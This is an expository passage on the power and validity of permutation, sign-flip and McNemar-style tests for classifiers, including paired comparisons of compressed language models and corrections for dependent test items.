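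Matching people in an analysis creates new groups, and a valid permutation test has to shuffle the labels within them. Alve used wrist-movement data to separate 23 people with depression from 32 without, with an AUC of 0.928 (p = 0.005). Five of the patients were in hospital, where the ward's routine might have explained their movements. Alve removed these five and ran a new permutation test on the remaining 50 people, which gave an AUC of 0.927 (p = 0.009). The patients had also worn their devices for fewer days, 17 on average compared with 23. Matching people on recording length reduced the AUC to 0.890. Alve had not completed a test that shuffled within the matched groups, and so reported this AUC without a p-value.

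## What determines power, and how to estimate it

A test can keep its false positive rate at α and still miss most real effects. Its power always refers to a particular effect:

power = P(p ≤ α, given an effect of a stated size).

Power depends on the effect size, the number of cases, α and the test statistic, so "this test has 80% power" means little unless all four are specified.

### One hundred held-out cases

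If a fixed model's predictions are unrelated to the labels of 100 independent held-out cases, each equally likely to be a patient or a control, the number of correct predictions follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses. The probability of 58 or more correct is 0.067, and the probability of 59 or more is 0.044. A test at α = 0.05 therefore rejects only at 59 or more correct, and its actual false positive rate is 0.044.

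Now suppose the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of new cases, is 60%. It then gets 59 or more of the 100 right with probability 0.62, so a researcher whose model is ten points better than chance will fail to show it 38% of the time.

| Cases | α | Correct answers needed | Actual false positive rate | Power at 55% true accuracy | Power at 60% | Power at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
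| 100 | 0.05 | 59 | 0.044 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 63 | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 113 | 0.038 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 217 | 0.049 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Lowering α to 0.01 halves the power at 60% accuracy, because significance then requires 63 correct answers instead of 59. Many researchers aim for a power of 0.8, which takes about 160 cases at 60% accuracy and more than 400 at 55%.

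Raising a test's false positive rate also raises its power. A test that rejected at 55 correct answers would detect the 60% model 87% of the time, but it would also reject 18% of true null hypotheses. Using a wrong null distribution can have the same effect without anyone noticing. In *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, Ali and Olivetti simulated 1,000 data sets for each of many settings and compared the permutation test with a binomial test on cross-validated accuracy. The binomial test missed fewer real effects, but that is no reason to prefer it, because it also rejected true null hypotheses more than 5% of the time. These extra false positives arose because the binomial test assumes independent predictions, whereas predictions from different folds are dependent because the folds share training data.

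*Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from tests that don't use permutations. At a nominal level of 2.5%, a Wald test, which divides an estimate by its estimated standard error, rejected a true null hypothesis in 564 of 5,000 simulated data sets (11.28%). The estimated standard error was zero each time. In another design, where the null hypothesis was false, the Wald test always rejected it and the valid tests never did. The Wald test's estimated standard error was probably zero there too, because all the data fell into a single bin. Comparing power makes sense only among tests that hold their level, and the power of those tests can differ widely. In one of the study's designs, three valid tests had power of 24%, 28% and 58% on the same data.

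### Why accuracy is a weak statistic

With 100 cases, accuracy can take only 101 values, so the test above has a false positive rate of 0.044 rather than 0.05. Using Hoeffding's random tie-breaking to bring the rate up to exactly 0.05 would raise power at 60% accuracy only from 0.62 to 0.64.

Accuracy loses much more by ignoring confidence. Most classifiers produce a score or a probability for each case, and accuracy records only which side of a threshold it falls on. A patient to whom the model gives a 51% chance of disease counts the same as one to whom it gives 95%. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve, with the same spread in both classes and centres 0.51 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the centres gives an accuracy of 60%. With 50 patients and 50 controls, the power at α = 0.05 is approximately:

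| Test statistic | Power |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 |
| AUC | 0.79 |
| Log score | 0.81 |

All three rows use the same model and cases. To reach a power of 0.81 with accuracy, the researcher would need about 160 cases, so using accuracy wastes more than a third of the data. In large samples, the ratio of required sample sizes approaches π/2, or about 1.57.

The log score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a patient and 0 for a control. Both become simple when the researcher keeps the model fixed and shuffles only the held-out labels. Write qᵢ for the predicted probability that person i is a patient, and yᵢ for the label. Then

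(qᵢ − yᵢ)² = qᵢ² − 2qᵢyᵢ + yᵢ².

Shuffling the labels changes only the sum of qᵢyᵢ in the Brier score, because the sums of qᵢ² and yᵢ² stay the same. The test therefore in effect checks whether the average predicted probability is higher for patients than for controls. With the log score, it compares the average log-odds, log(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)). In the example, the two scores have almost the same power.

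A model whose probabilities are all too high by the same amount has a worse Brier score, but its p-value doesn't change. One confident mistake can dominate the total log score. If a model gives zero probability of disease to a patient who has it, the score is minus infinity, so researchers usually keep probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. AUC avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking.

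Tests for group differences can also use predicted probabilities directly, as in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019). That test approximates the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, concludes that the 2019 test should therefore lose no information in large samples, unlike a test based on accuracy.

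Power also depends on the quality of the classifier. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) tests whether a classifier's probabilities are right by training a second model, the distinguisher, to tell real data from data that follow those probabilities, and uses the distinguisher's AUC as evidence. A poor distinguisher lowers the power because its AUC falls short of the best possible one, but it does not raise the false positive rate. The paper favours a form of cross-validation over a single split because it gives the distinguisher more data to learn from.

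A sensitive score is not necessarily the right one for choosing a model. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives the example of a lender scoring ten loan applicants, where the wrong one of two models has the higher AUC. The Brier score gives equal weight to every risk threshold, so a lender who approves only people with a 90% chance of repaying would be judging models mostly on thresholds the lender never uses. These drawbacks matter less for a test against chance, because the null hypothesis is the same for every score. The researcher still has to choose the score before seeing the results, or repeat the choice for every shuffle.

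### Comparing classifiers with tests of group means

Even the log score needs held-out cases, and those cases cannot help to train the model. A researcher who only wants to know whether patients and controls differ can avoid this cost by comparing the groups directly, without a classifier. The usual tool for comparing means is Hotelling's T², which extends the t-test to several features:

T² ∝ (x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₀),

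where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the average feature values in the two groups and Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The researcher can shuffle the labels and recompute T² just as with accuracy.

Jonathan Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*. Their basic simulation had 40 cases with 23 normally distributed features each. The class means differed by the same amount in every feature. They ran 300 shuffles on each of 1,000 simulated data sets, so their power estimates have standard errors of at most 1.6 percentage points. They left the +1 out of the p-value but rejected the null hypothesis only when the p-value was strictly below 0.05, which with 300 shuffles gives a false positive rate of 15/301, just under 5%.

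Nine of the statistics compared the groups directly, and seven were the accuracies of linear classifiers. The direct comparisons had more power, most clearly for effects of intermediate size. For those effects, Hotelling's test had about twice the power of the resubstitution accuracy of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier built from the same means and covariances. The pattern was similar with 400 cases and 230 features. When the data had heavy tails, the direct comparisons still had more power, but the difference was smaller.

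The ranking of the methods depended on the direction of the effect. When the class means differed along a direction in which the features vary a lot, the direct tests designed for many features had much more power. When they differed along a direction with little variation, neither approach was clearly better, and the methods without regularisation had the most power. Regularisation, which simplifies or shrinks a model's estimates to make them more stable, hid the effect in this case.

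Real data gave a similar result. About 200 people had each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds in a brain scanner. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested whether small brain regions responded differently to the two kinds of sound. A direct test found 1,232 regions that did. A test based on the accuracy of a support vector machine, with the same shuffles and the same correction for multiple testing, found 441, including 399 that the direct test also found. Nobody knows which regions truly respond differently, so these counts are not estimates of power, but the direct test's greater power is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

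Resubstitution accuracy, measured on the training cases, avoids giving up data to a held-out set. It fails when the model can fit any labels at all. A linear classifier with 39 features can separate 40 cases perfectly however they are labelled, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. The true labels then score 100%, and so does every shuffle, which makes b equal to B and the p-value

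(B + 1)/(B + 1) = 1.

If a classifier can perfectly separate every possible labelling of the data, its resubstitution accuracy is always 100% and the test can never reject, however large the effect. Even with only 23 features, a standard counting theorem shows that a linear classifier can perfectly separate about 90% of all possible labellings of 40 points. This explains why the support vector machine with almost no regularisation had so little power in the simulations when scored by resubstitution accuracy. When cases greatly outnumber features, resubstitution accuracy can work well and avoids the extra computation of cross-validation.

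When researchers need to evaluate the classifier itself, for example because doctors want to use it for diagnosis, a test of group means is no substitute. For such cases, Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend larger test sets and strong regularisation. In their simulations, a support vector machine with a fixed, heavy penalty had more power than one with a penalty tuned for accuracy.

They also recommend replacing ordinary cross-validation with the leave-one-out bootstrap. The researcher draws many training sets by sampling the data with replacement, trains a model on each, and scores every case using only the models that did not train on it. A case can then be classified correctly by, say, 35% or 70% of the models, so the statistic can take more distinct values. Power increased with the number of training sets but stayed below that of the direct tests. The method also takes more computation.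 With 50 bootstrap samples, each shuffle requires 50 training runs, compared with four for four-fold cross-validation.

### How accuracy can be rate-optimal and still lose

These simulations seem to conflict with a theoretical result in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*, by Ilmun Kim, Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues. They proved that for two normal distributions with the same covariance, a test based on the held-out accuracy of LDA is rate-optimal. This means that its power depends on the sample size, the number of features and the effect size in the same way as the power of the best possible test, except for a constant.

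Let n be the total number of cases, half from each class, and d the number of features. Let ρ be the distance between the class means, measured relative to the spread within the classes. Kim and colleagues study weak effects and let n and d grow together. If the covariance is known and half the cases are held out, power is approximately

best possible test: Φ(nρ²/√(32d) − z)

accuracy of LDA: Φ(nρ²/√(32πd) − z),

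where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The only difference is the π under the second square root, which multiplies the signal by 1/√π, or 0.564. The accuracy test therefore needs √π, or about 1.77, times as many cases for the same power.

A constant factor doesn't change the rate, but it can greatly change a study's power. Suppose the best test has 80% power, which requires a signal term of 2.49. The signal term for accuracy is then 0.564 × 2.49 = 1.40, and its power is Φ(1.40 − 1.645), or about 40%. This agrees with the roughly twofold gap that Rosenblatt and colleagues found at intermediate effect sizes, although their comparison used resubstitution accuracy and only 40 cases. With enough data, both tests will detect the effect almost every time, as the theory predicts, but with the amount of data typical of a brain-imaging study, the best test will detect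 it about twice as often as the accuracy test.

The constant, 0.564, is the product of two factors, one for each of the losses described above. Recording only whether each prediction is right multiplies the signal by √(2/π), or 0.80. Training on half the cases and testing on the other half multiplies it by 1/√2, or 0.71. For balanced classes and a known covariance, an even split is best. With the 80/20 split common in machine learning, the 40% power in the example would fall to about 30%. This agrees with Valente and colleagues' finding that repeated split-half cross-validation was the most powerful scheme.

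The 2017 preprint of *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* gave a much higher estimate, that accuracy requires 2π or about 6.3 times as many cases. Rosenblatt and colleagues deduced this from the 2016 draft of *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*, and it is too high for two reasons. First, the draft's variance for the held-out error was double what it should have been, because it divided by the number of held-out cases in one class instead of both. This made the ratio between the signal terms √(2π) instead of √π. Second, 2π is the square of that ratio. Squaring is correct for most statistics, because their signal grows with √n, but here the signal grows in proportion to n, since extra cases both improve the classifier and make its measured accuracy more precise. The correct factor for the number of cases is therefore √π. The published version of Rosenblatt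 and colleagues' paper no longer contains the 6.3.

All these comparisons favour tests of means partly because the classes differed in their means. In the XOR example, the group means are identical, so Hotelling's test has almost no power, however many people the study includes, although a decision tree can classify everyone correctly. Rosenblatt and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a researcher can add products of features to the data and then compare means, which would work for XOR. However, the researcher has to guess which products matter, and adding many useless ones lowers power.

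A neural network can learn useful features if it has enough data. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that an earlier comparison favouring neural networks used large samples with few dimensions, and they doubt that such learning is possible with 40 cases. Kim and colleagues' advice is compatible with this. They recommend a specially designed test when data are scarce or have little structure and the researcher can say in advance what difference to look for. For plentiful, highly structured data, such as photographs of two species of beetle, they recommend a flexible classifier. They also proved that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by a fixed amount as the data grow, the power of the permutation test approaches 1. This result holds for any classifier, including a neural network, but it doesn't show how much data is enough.

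### Estimating power by simulation

For most classifiers there is no power formula, and the researcher has to simulate. The procedure is:

1. Choose an effect and write a program that generates data containing it, with the same number of cases and the same grouping as the planned study.
2. Generate one data set and run the whole test on it, including every shuffle, every fold and any tuning. Record whether p is at or below α.
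3. Repeat this for S independent data sets. The estimated power is the number of rejections divided by S.

If the true power is P, the standard error of the estimate is

√(P(1 − P)/S).

With S = 200 data sets and a true power of 0.8, the standard error of the estimated power is 0.028, so the estimate will usually be between about 0.74 and 0.86. Halving the standard error takes four times as many data sets.

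Each data set needs one analysis with the true labels and one for each shuffle, and each analysis trains one model per fold. With B shuffles and K folds, the total number of training runs is S × (B + 1) × K. For 200 data sets, 199 shuffles and ten folds, that is

200 × 200 × 10 = 400,000.

This takes 4.6 days on one machine if each run takes one second, and nine months if each takes one minute. Rosenblatt and colleagues needed about 1.2 million training runs for each cross-validated classifier at each effect size, which was practical because each run fitted a linear model to 30 cases. Using fewer shuffles reduces the computing time but also lowers the power somewhat.

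The simulation takes far less computation if the planned study has a single held-out set and will shuffle only its labels. Each simulated data set then needs only one training run, so 200 runs are enough. However, the simulation has to use the same test as the planned study. Kim and colleagues point out that shuffling all the labels and retraining may be more powerful than shuffling only the held-out labels, because the shuffled accuracies can take more values.

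A power estimate is accurate only if the assumed effect is realistic. A sensible choice is the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and estimating power at several effect sizes gives a curve instead of one number. The form of the effect also matters, since Rosenblatt and colleagues' ranking of methods changed with the direction of the difference between the means. One way to get realistic data is to take real scans from healthy people, label a random half "patient", and add a known change to that half. This keeps the real correlations between features. Resampling a small pilot study with replacement is riskier, because copies of the same person can end up in both the training and test folds and make the classifier look too accurate.

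The researcher should also run the simulation with no effect. The proportion of rejections should be at or below α, apart from random error. With 200 data sets and α = 0.05, at most 10 rejections are expected, and the standard error of the proportion is 0.015. Getting 25 rejections would be a clear sign that the test is invalid and its power estimates are unusable.

### Why one small p-value is not an estimate of power

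Power is how often a test would detect a real effect across many data sets, and a single study supplies only one. In the example with 100 cases and a true accuracy of 60%, the middle 90% of studies would get between 52 and 68 cases right, with p-values from 0.38 down to 0.0002. All these studies have the same power, 0.62, so you can't tell a study's power from its p-value.

Some researchers put the accuracy they observed into a power formula as if it were the true accuracy. This adds no information, because the calculated power depends only on the score that already gave the p-value. If a classifier gets exactly 59 of 100 cases right, which barely reaches significance, the formula will always give a power of 0.54.

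The calculation is also biased if researchers do it only after significant results. Suppose the true accuracy is 55% and the power is 0.24. The studies that reach significance have an average accuracy of about 61%. Someone who takes that as the true accuracy will calculate a power of about 0.7 and plan a replication of the same size, which will fail to reach significance about three times out of four.

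Brain-imaging studies are often small enough for this to matter. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, combined several reviews of the field and found a median sample size of 89 across 642 studies. For a model with 75% true accuracy and 100 independent test cases, under the binomial distribution, measured accuracy falls within about 7 percentage points of the true value 90% of the time. For cross-validation on real brain scans, the corresponding range was at least 10 points either way.

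Varoquaux also showed how much room this leaves for choosing a favourable result. He took one person's brain scans from a study of faces and places and reversed the labels in half of the 12 scanning sessions, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He ran almost 50 standard analyses on these scans. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%, but with six sessions some reached 57%, and with four some reached 71%. In most of the reviews he examined, published accuracies fell as sample sizes grew. Selective publication of significant results would produce that pattern, although larger studies may also include more varied patients, who are harder to classify.

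## Comparing two trained models on the same test cases

Models often beat chance easily, and researchers then want to know which of two trained models is better. Shuffling the labels is the wrong test for this because it breaks the link between the labels and both models' predictions at once. Its null hypothesis is therefore that neither model has learned anything, which is false for two useful models even when they are equally accurate.

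Suppose again that there are 100 brain scans, 90 from healthy people and 10 from patients. Model A classifies everyone as healthy and gets 90 right. Model B classifies 20 people as patients, including all ten real patients, and also gets 90 right. After the labels are shuffled, A still scores 90, but B scores about 74 on average, because only about two of the ten "patient" labels fall among the 20 people B picked. B matches A's score only if all ten fall among those 20, which has a probability of about 1 in 94 million. A researcher who used the difference in accuracy as the test statistic would get this probability as the p-value, even though the two models are equally accurate. The test would be correct to reject independence between the labels and the predictions, but the researcher wanted to know whether the models differ in accuracy.

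The mistake can go unnoticed because shuffling the labels gives nearly the same p-value as the correct test when the classes are balanced and both models predict "patient" equally often.

### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test swaps the two models' scores without changing the labels or predictions. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores of models A and B on case i, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are exchangeable within each case, meaning that (aᵢ, bᵢ) has the same joint distribution as (bᵢ, aᵢ). If the cases are also independent, swapping the scores in any selection of cases does not change the distribution of the data.

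A swap turns dᵢ into −dᵢ. Each shuffle therefore tosses a coin for every case and computes

T* = (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ)/n,

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The researcher compares these values with the real average difference and calculates the p-value as before. The 2ⁿ possible sign patterns form a group, so the earlier proof applies. The test needs only the stored scores and no retraining.

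Suppose A gets 85 of 100 held-out cases right and B gets 75. Both are right on 70 cases and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 20, and A is right on 15 of those. Swapping two equal scores changes nothing, so only the 20 disagreements matter. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to swap them, and A ends up with at least 15 of the 20 in 21,700 of these. The one-sided p-value is 0.021. A two-sided test also counts the 21,700 ways in which B ends up with at least 15, which gives

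p = 43,400/1,048,576 = 0.041.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which uses n_A, the number of cases that only A gets right, and n_B, the number that only B gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so n_A follows the distribution of heads in n_A + n_B fair coin tosses. Flipping the signs at random is equivalent to tossing these coins, so the two tests give identical p-values. Quinn McNemar's original 1947 test used an approximation, comparing (n_A − n_B)²/(n_A + n_B) with a chi-squared distribution, but computers make the exact test just as easy. In the example, McNemar's statistic is 5 and the approximate p-value is 0.025, which is smaller than the exact one.

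Ignoring the pairing is a different error. Treating 85% and 75% as results from two separate groups of 100 cases gives a p-value of about 0.08. That calculation overestimates the random variation in the difference, because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same cases.

The same gap in accuracy can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the models disagree. All three rows below have a ten-point gap on 100 cases.

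| Disagreements | Only A right | Only B right | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.154 |

With five disagreements or fewer, a two-sided test can't reach the 5% level at all, since even a clean sweep gives 2/2⁵ = 0.063.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, derive a formula for the power. Let N be the number of cases, δ the true gap in accuracy and f the proportion of cases on which the models disagree. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, power is approximately

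Φ(δ√(N/f) − 1.645).

To detect a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy with 80% power, a researcher needs about 6,200 test cases if the models disagree on 10% of them, but only about 1,200 if they disagree on 2%. Planning the comparison therefore requires an estimate of how often the models disagree, as well as of their accuracy.

### Finding damage in compressed language models

Kübler and colleagues used the exact one-sided test to check whether compression had made language models less accurate. The test was one-sided because only a loss of accuracy mattered. Engineers compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. They usually check the compressed model's average benchmark scores and call a small drop negligible without a statistical test.

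The main experiments compared Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with altered versions of itself on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The p-values here were calculated from all the questions pooled together.

| Change | Only original right | Only altered version right | Drop in accuracy (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same command run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
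| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In the first row, some answers changed even though the same model answered the same questions and always chose its most likely next word. This can happen because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. A tiny difference in the total can change one word and then the rest of the answer. Four changes that in theory make no difference, including a switch to another type of chip, changed whether 1.3% to 2.8% of answers were correct. None of them significantly reduced accuracy.

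The two middle rows have almost the same number of disagreements, 2,201 and 2,283, but the gains and losses cancel in only one of them. This counts against an earlier proposal to judge compression by how many answers change. Pairing the answers makes the estimate more precise. For the 8-bit cache, the standard error of the drop is 0.19 points, but treating the two sets of answers as independent would raise it to 0.44 points and raise p from 0.00002 to about 0.04.

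Some of the weaker findings need more caution. Besides pooling the questions, Kübler and colleagues tested the largest standardised drop on any one benchmark and combined the six separate p-values using Fisher's method. They flagged a version if any of these three tests gave p below 0.05. This rule guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. A version with 8-bit weights lost 0.11 points, and its p-value was 0.21 on the pooled test and 0.013 or 0.014 on the other two. They examined 13 compressed versions across four models, so one such result could easily be due to chance. The p-values for the 8-bit cache and the 4-bit weights are small enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction.

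Questions that both versions always get right, or always get wrong, take computing time and add nothing to the test. The researchers ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions from one benchmark, with some randomness in its choice of words, and found 5,604 questions on which its correctness never changed. The remaining questions included 1,662 of the 1,864 disagreements caused by the 8-bit cache. The shortened benchmark is good for detecting damage, but its average score doesn't estimate accuracy on the full set.

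### Exchangeable scores and equal averages

"The two models are equally good" can mean two things. One is that their scores are exchangeable within each case, which is what the sign-flip test assumes. The other is that their average scores are equal:

E(aᵢ) = E(bᵢ).

For independent cases scored right or wrong, models A and B have equal accuracy exactly when their scores on each case are exchangeable. Each model's accuracy is the probability that both models are right plus the probability that only that model is right. The accuracies are therefore equal exactly when "only A is right" and "only B is right" are equally likely, which is also all that exchangeability requires.

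Graded scores, however, can have equal averages without being exchangeable. Suppose a reader marks summaries written by two models from 0 to 1. Model A scores 0.1 higher than B on 90% of documents and 0.9 lower on the other 10%, where it misses the main point. The averages are equal, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, but swapping the two models' scores would change the distribution of the differences between them.

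With 20 documents, there is a 12% chance that the sample contains none of A's failures. A then wins on all 20 documents, and p is 2/2²⁰, or 0.000002. Across all such samples, with or without failures, a two-sided sign-flip test at the 5% level rejects in 12.4% of cases. These rejections are correct if the null hypothesis is exchangeability, but they are false positives for anyone who concludes that A is better on average. With 100 documents the rate is 6.8%, and it approaches 5% as the number grows. The mismatch therefore matters most when the test set is small and a model occasionally fails badly. A plot of the differences will often reveal it, but not if the sample contains no failures.

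Converting graded scores to right or wrong would avoid the problem, but it loses information. Kübler and colleagues scored answers to a set of trick questions by their overlap with reference answers. Compressing a model to 4-bit weights lowered its average score from 59.2% to 55.3%. The sign-flip test on the graded scores gave p = 0.00001. Counting only which model scored higher on each question gave p = 0.023, and counting every score above 50% as right gave p = 0.042.

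The usual alternative to sign flips is the paired Z-test, which divides the average difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. It is a test of equal averages and doesn't need symmetric differences, but it relies on having enough cases. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared the two tests for judging machine translation systems. Human ratings of translations are expensive, so they combined a few with automatic scores for many more sentences:

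estimated difference = d̄ + λ(f̄_U − f̄_L).

Here d̄ is the average difference in human ratings between the two systems, while f̄_L and f̄_U are the average differences in automatic scores on the rated and unrated sentences. The second term adjusts for the possibility that the rated sentences happen to suit one system. The weight λ comes from the data and is larger when the automatic scores track the human ratings well.

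Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons of two equally good systems, with 20 to 200 rated sentences and 800 unrated ones in each data set. They varied the correlation between human and automatic differences and how heavy the tails were. For each setting, they generated 10,000 data sets and used 1,000 sign flips per data set. With human ratings alone, the Z-test's false positive rate at the 5% level never exceeded 5.9%. With automatic scores added, it reached 12.3% when there were 20 rated sentences, a high correlation and heavy tails. The sign-flip test's rate in that setting was 4.9%.

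Most of the Z-test's excess false positives came from estimating variances and a covariance from so few ratings. When the researchers supplied the true values, the false positive rate fell to 4.1%. The sign-flip test accounts for this estimation error because it recalculates everything, including λ, after each shuffle. It first subtracts the average automatic difference from every sentence's automatic difference, then flips the signs of a sentence's human and automatic differences together. Without the subtraction, a biased automatic score makes the test too conservative.

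All the simulated differences came from symmetric distributions, as the sign-flip test requires, so the simulation doesn't cover cases like the summaries above. On real translations the Z-test had higher power, especially with few human ratings. Its extra false positives probably explain part of that advantage.

### F-scores and other totals

Some measures of performance are not averages over cases. A program that extracts facts from text can miss true facts and report false ones. Recall is the proportion of the true facts that it finds, and precision is the proportion of its reported facts that are true. The F-score combines them:

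F = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

The difference in F-score is not an average of per-sentence differences dᵢ, so flipping signs is not enough. For every shuffle, the researcher has to swap the models' outputs, recount the true and false facts for each model, and recalculate both F-scores.

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, did this for two methods of finding which words in a sentence modify others. The text contained 103 such relations. Both methods found 19 of them, the first alone found 28 more, and the second alone found 6. Both also reported the same 5 false relations, the first alone reported 43 more, and the second alone reported 9. In total, 28 + 6 + 43 + 9 = 86 responses came from only one method. Yeh assigned each of these at random to one method or the other, and repeated this 1,048,576 times.

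| Measure | First method | Second method | Shuffles at least as extreme | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45.6% | 24.3% | 96 | 0.00009 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 64.1% | 25,770 | 0.025 |
| F-score | 47.5% | 35.2% | 14,794 | 0.014 |

Recall doesn't depend on the false relations, so its test reduces to an exact McNemar test on 28 against 6. For precision, a standard chi-squared test that treats the methods as independent gave a two-sided p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, while the shuffles gave less than 0.04. Yeh found that the methods' successes were usually correlated. In ten comparisons between two quite different techniques, the median correlation was 0.38. At that correlation, a test that assumes independence overestimates the standard deviation of the difference by 27%.

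Swapping single responses between two methods can separate errors that come from the same mistake. If a method attaches a phrase to the wrong word, it misses a true relation and reports a false one. Separate swaps can give the same method both the right attachment and the wrong one, which neither method would have produced. They also treat the two errors as independent evidence, which can make the p-value too small. Swapping all of a sentence's responses at once keeps these errors together. Yeh recognised that dependence between test items was an unsolved problem for permutation tests.

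Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, swap whole sentences and also do away with random sampling. Their method works when the statistic depends on a total of whole numbers, one from each sentence, such as the difference in the number of correctly labelled words. Suppose model A labels 3, 1 and 1 more words correctly than B in three sentences. After the first sentence, the total is 3 or −3. The second adds or subtracts 1, giving 4, 2, −2 or −4. The third gives these totals:

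| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to reach it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two different sets of swaps lead to a total of 3, and the method stores only how many there are. This saves much computation when there are many sentences, because each added sentence doubles the number of possible sets of swaps but extends the range of totals only by the sentence's length. The final table gives the exact p-value, so there is no sampling error and no need to add one to the counts.

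A faster version splits the sentences in half, finds the distribution for each half in the same way, and combines the two distributions with the fast Fourier transform. On simulated results for 10,000 sentences, it took about a tenth of a second, ten times faster than drawing 20,000 random shuffles. Zmigrod and colleagues also extended the approach to differences in F-score, which depend on several totals.

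### Choosing what to swap

The sign-flip test assumes that the units it flips are independent of each other. A sentence is a better unit than a single response, but sometimes the unit must be larger than a sentence. Suppose the 20 disagreements in the first example were questions about four reading passages, with five questions on each. Model A was right on every question about three of the passages, and B was right on every question about the fourth. A is then right on 15 of the 20 questions, as before, and flipping each question separately gives p = 0.041. But questions about the same passage are not independent here, and flipping each passage as a whole gives p = 10/16, or 0.625.

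The second figure is correct because the models differ on four passages, and the number of questions about each is arbitrary. If two equally good models always succeeded or failed on whole passages like this, the question-by-question test would reject the null hypothesis unless each model did better on two passages, giving a false positive rate of 62.5%. When a model gets only some of a passage's questions right, the researcher adds up the differences within the passage and flips the sign of the sum.

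Repeated answers to the same question are not independent either. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so testers run a small benchmark several times to reduce the noise. If a researcher counted three identical runs as separate evidence, 15 against 5 would become 45 against 15 and p would fall from 0.041 to 0.0001, even though the repeats added no information. Kübler and colleagues therefore average each question's scores over all its runs before flipping signs. They tested an OpenAI model this way, using 24 answers to every question. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of text lowered its accuracy from 65.6% to 58.6% (p = 0.00001). Compressing its cache to 8 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points (p = 0.39).

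The dependent unit can be less obvious than a passage. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) studied surveys in which a language model plays many imaginary customers and reacts to two advertising messages. They compared messages, not models, but the statistics are the same. So that the result would not depend on one wording, they wrote several paraphrases of each message and showed them to every customer.

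They then split 50 paraphrases of one message about sneakers into two halves, so that there was no real difference to detect. Two standard paired tests, which treated each customer as an independent case, were significant in more than 80% of samples in some settings, at a nominal level of 5%. A slightly more appealing paraphrase pushes most customers in the same direction, so adding customers only makes a chance difference in wording look more significant.

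Helm and Priebe instead averaged the difference over all customers for each paraphrase and flipped the signs of these averages. On data from ten language models, the false positive rate was then close to or below the nominal level. But the number of paraphrases now limits the test. With only five paraphrases, as with five disagreements, an exact two-sided test can't reach the 5% level. For nearly every model, 20 paraphrases with five repeats each gave more power than five paraphrases with 20 repeats each.

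Whether wording has to be treated as a unit depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared up to 15 language models on four benchmarks of 2,365 questions each. Every model answered each question under the same 16 combinations of instructions and answer order, and Li and Ni averaged over these prompts before comparing models. They treated the questions as a random sample and the prompts as fixed, so their statistical guarantee covers new questions but not new prompts. The results still carried over fairly well when they later wrote four new sets of instructions for one benchmark, which reversed 1 of 93 established differences.

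Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and Li and Ni tested each pair in two settings, with and without solved examples in the prompt. At a 5% level for each test, about ten of these 210 comparisons would be false positives if all the models were equal. Li and Ni used wider confidence intervals to account for these multiple comparisons. To check the intervals, they extended the swap to many models by shuffling the models' names within each question, which makes all the models equally good while preserving how hard each question is. They made 200 shuffled data sets per benchmark, and their method wrongly found a difference in at least one pair in 5.0% to 7.0% of them. This is compatible with the intended 5%, given a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points.

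### Two models, not two ways of training

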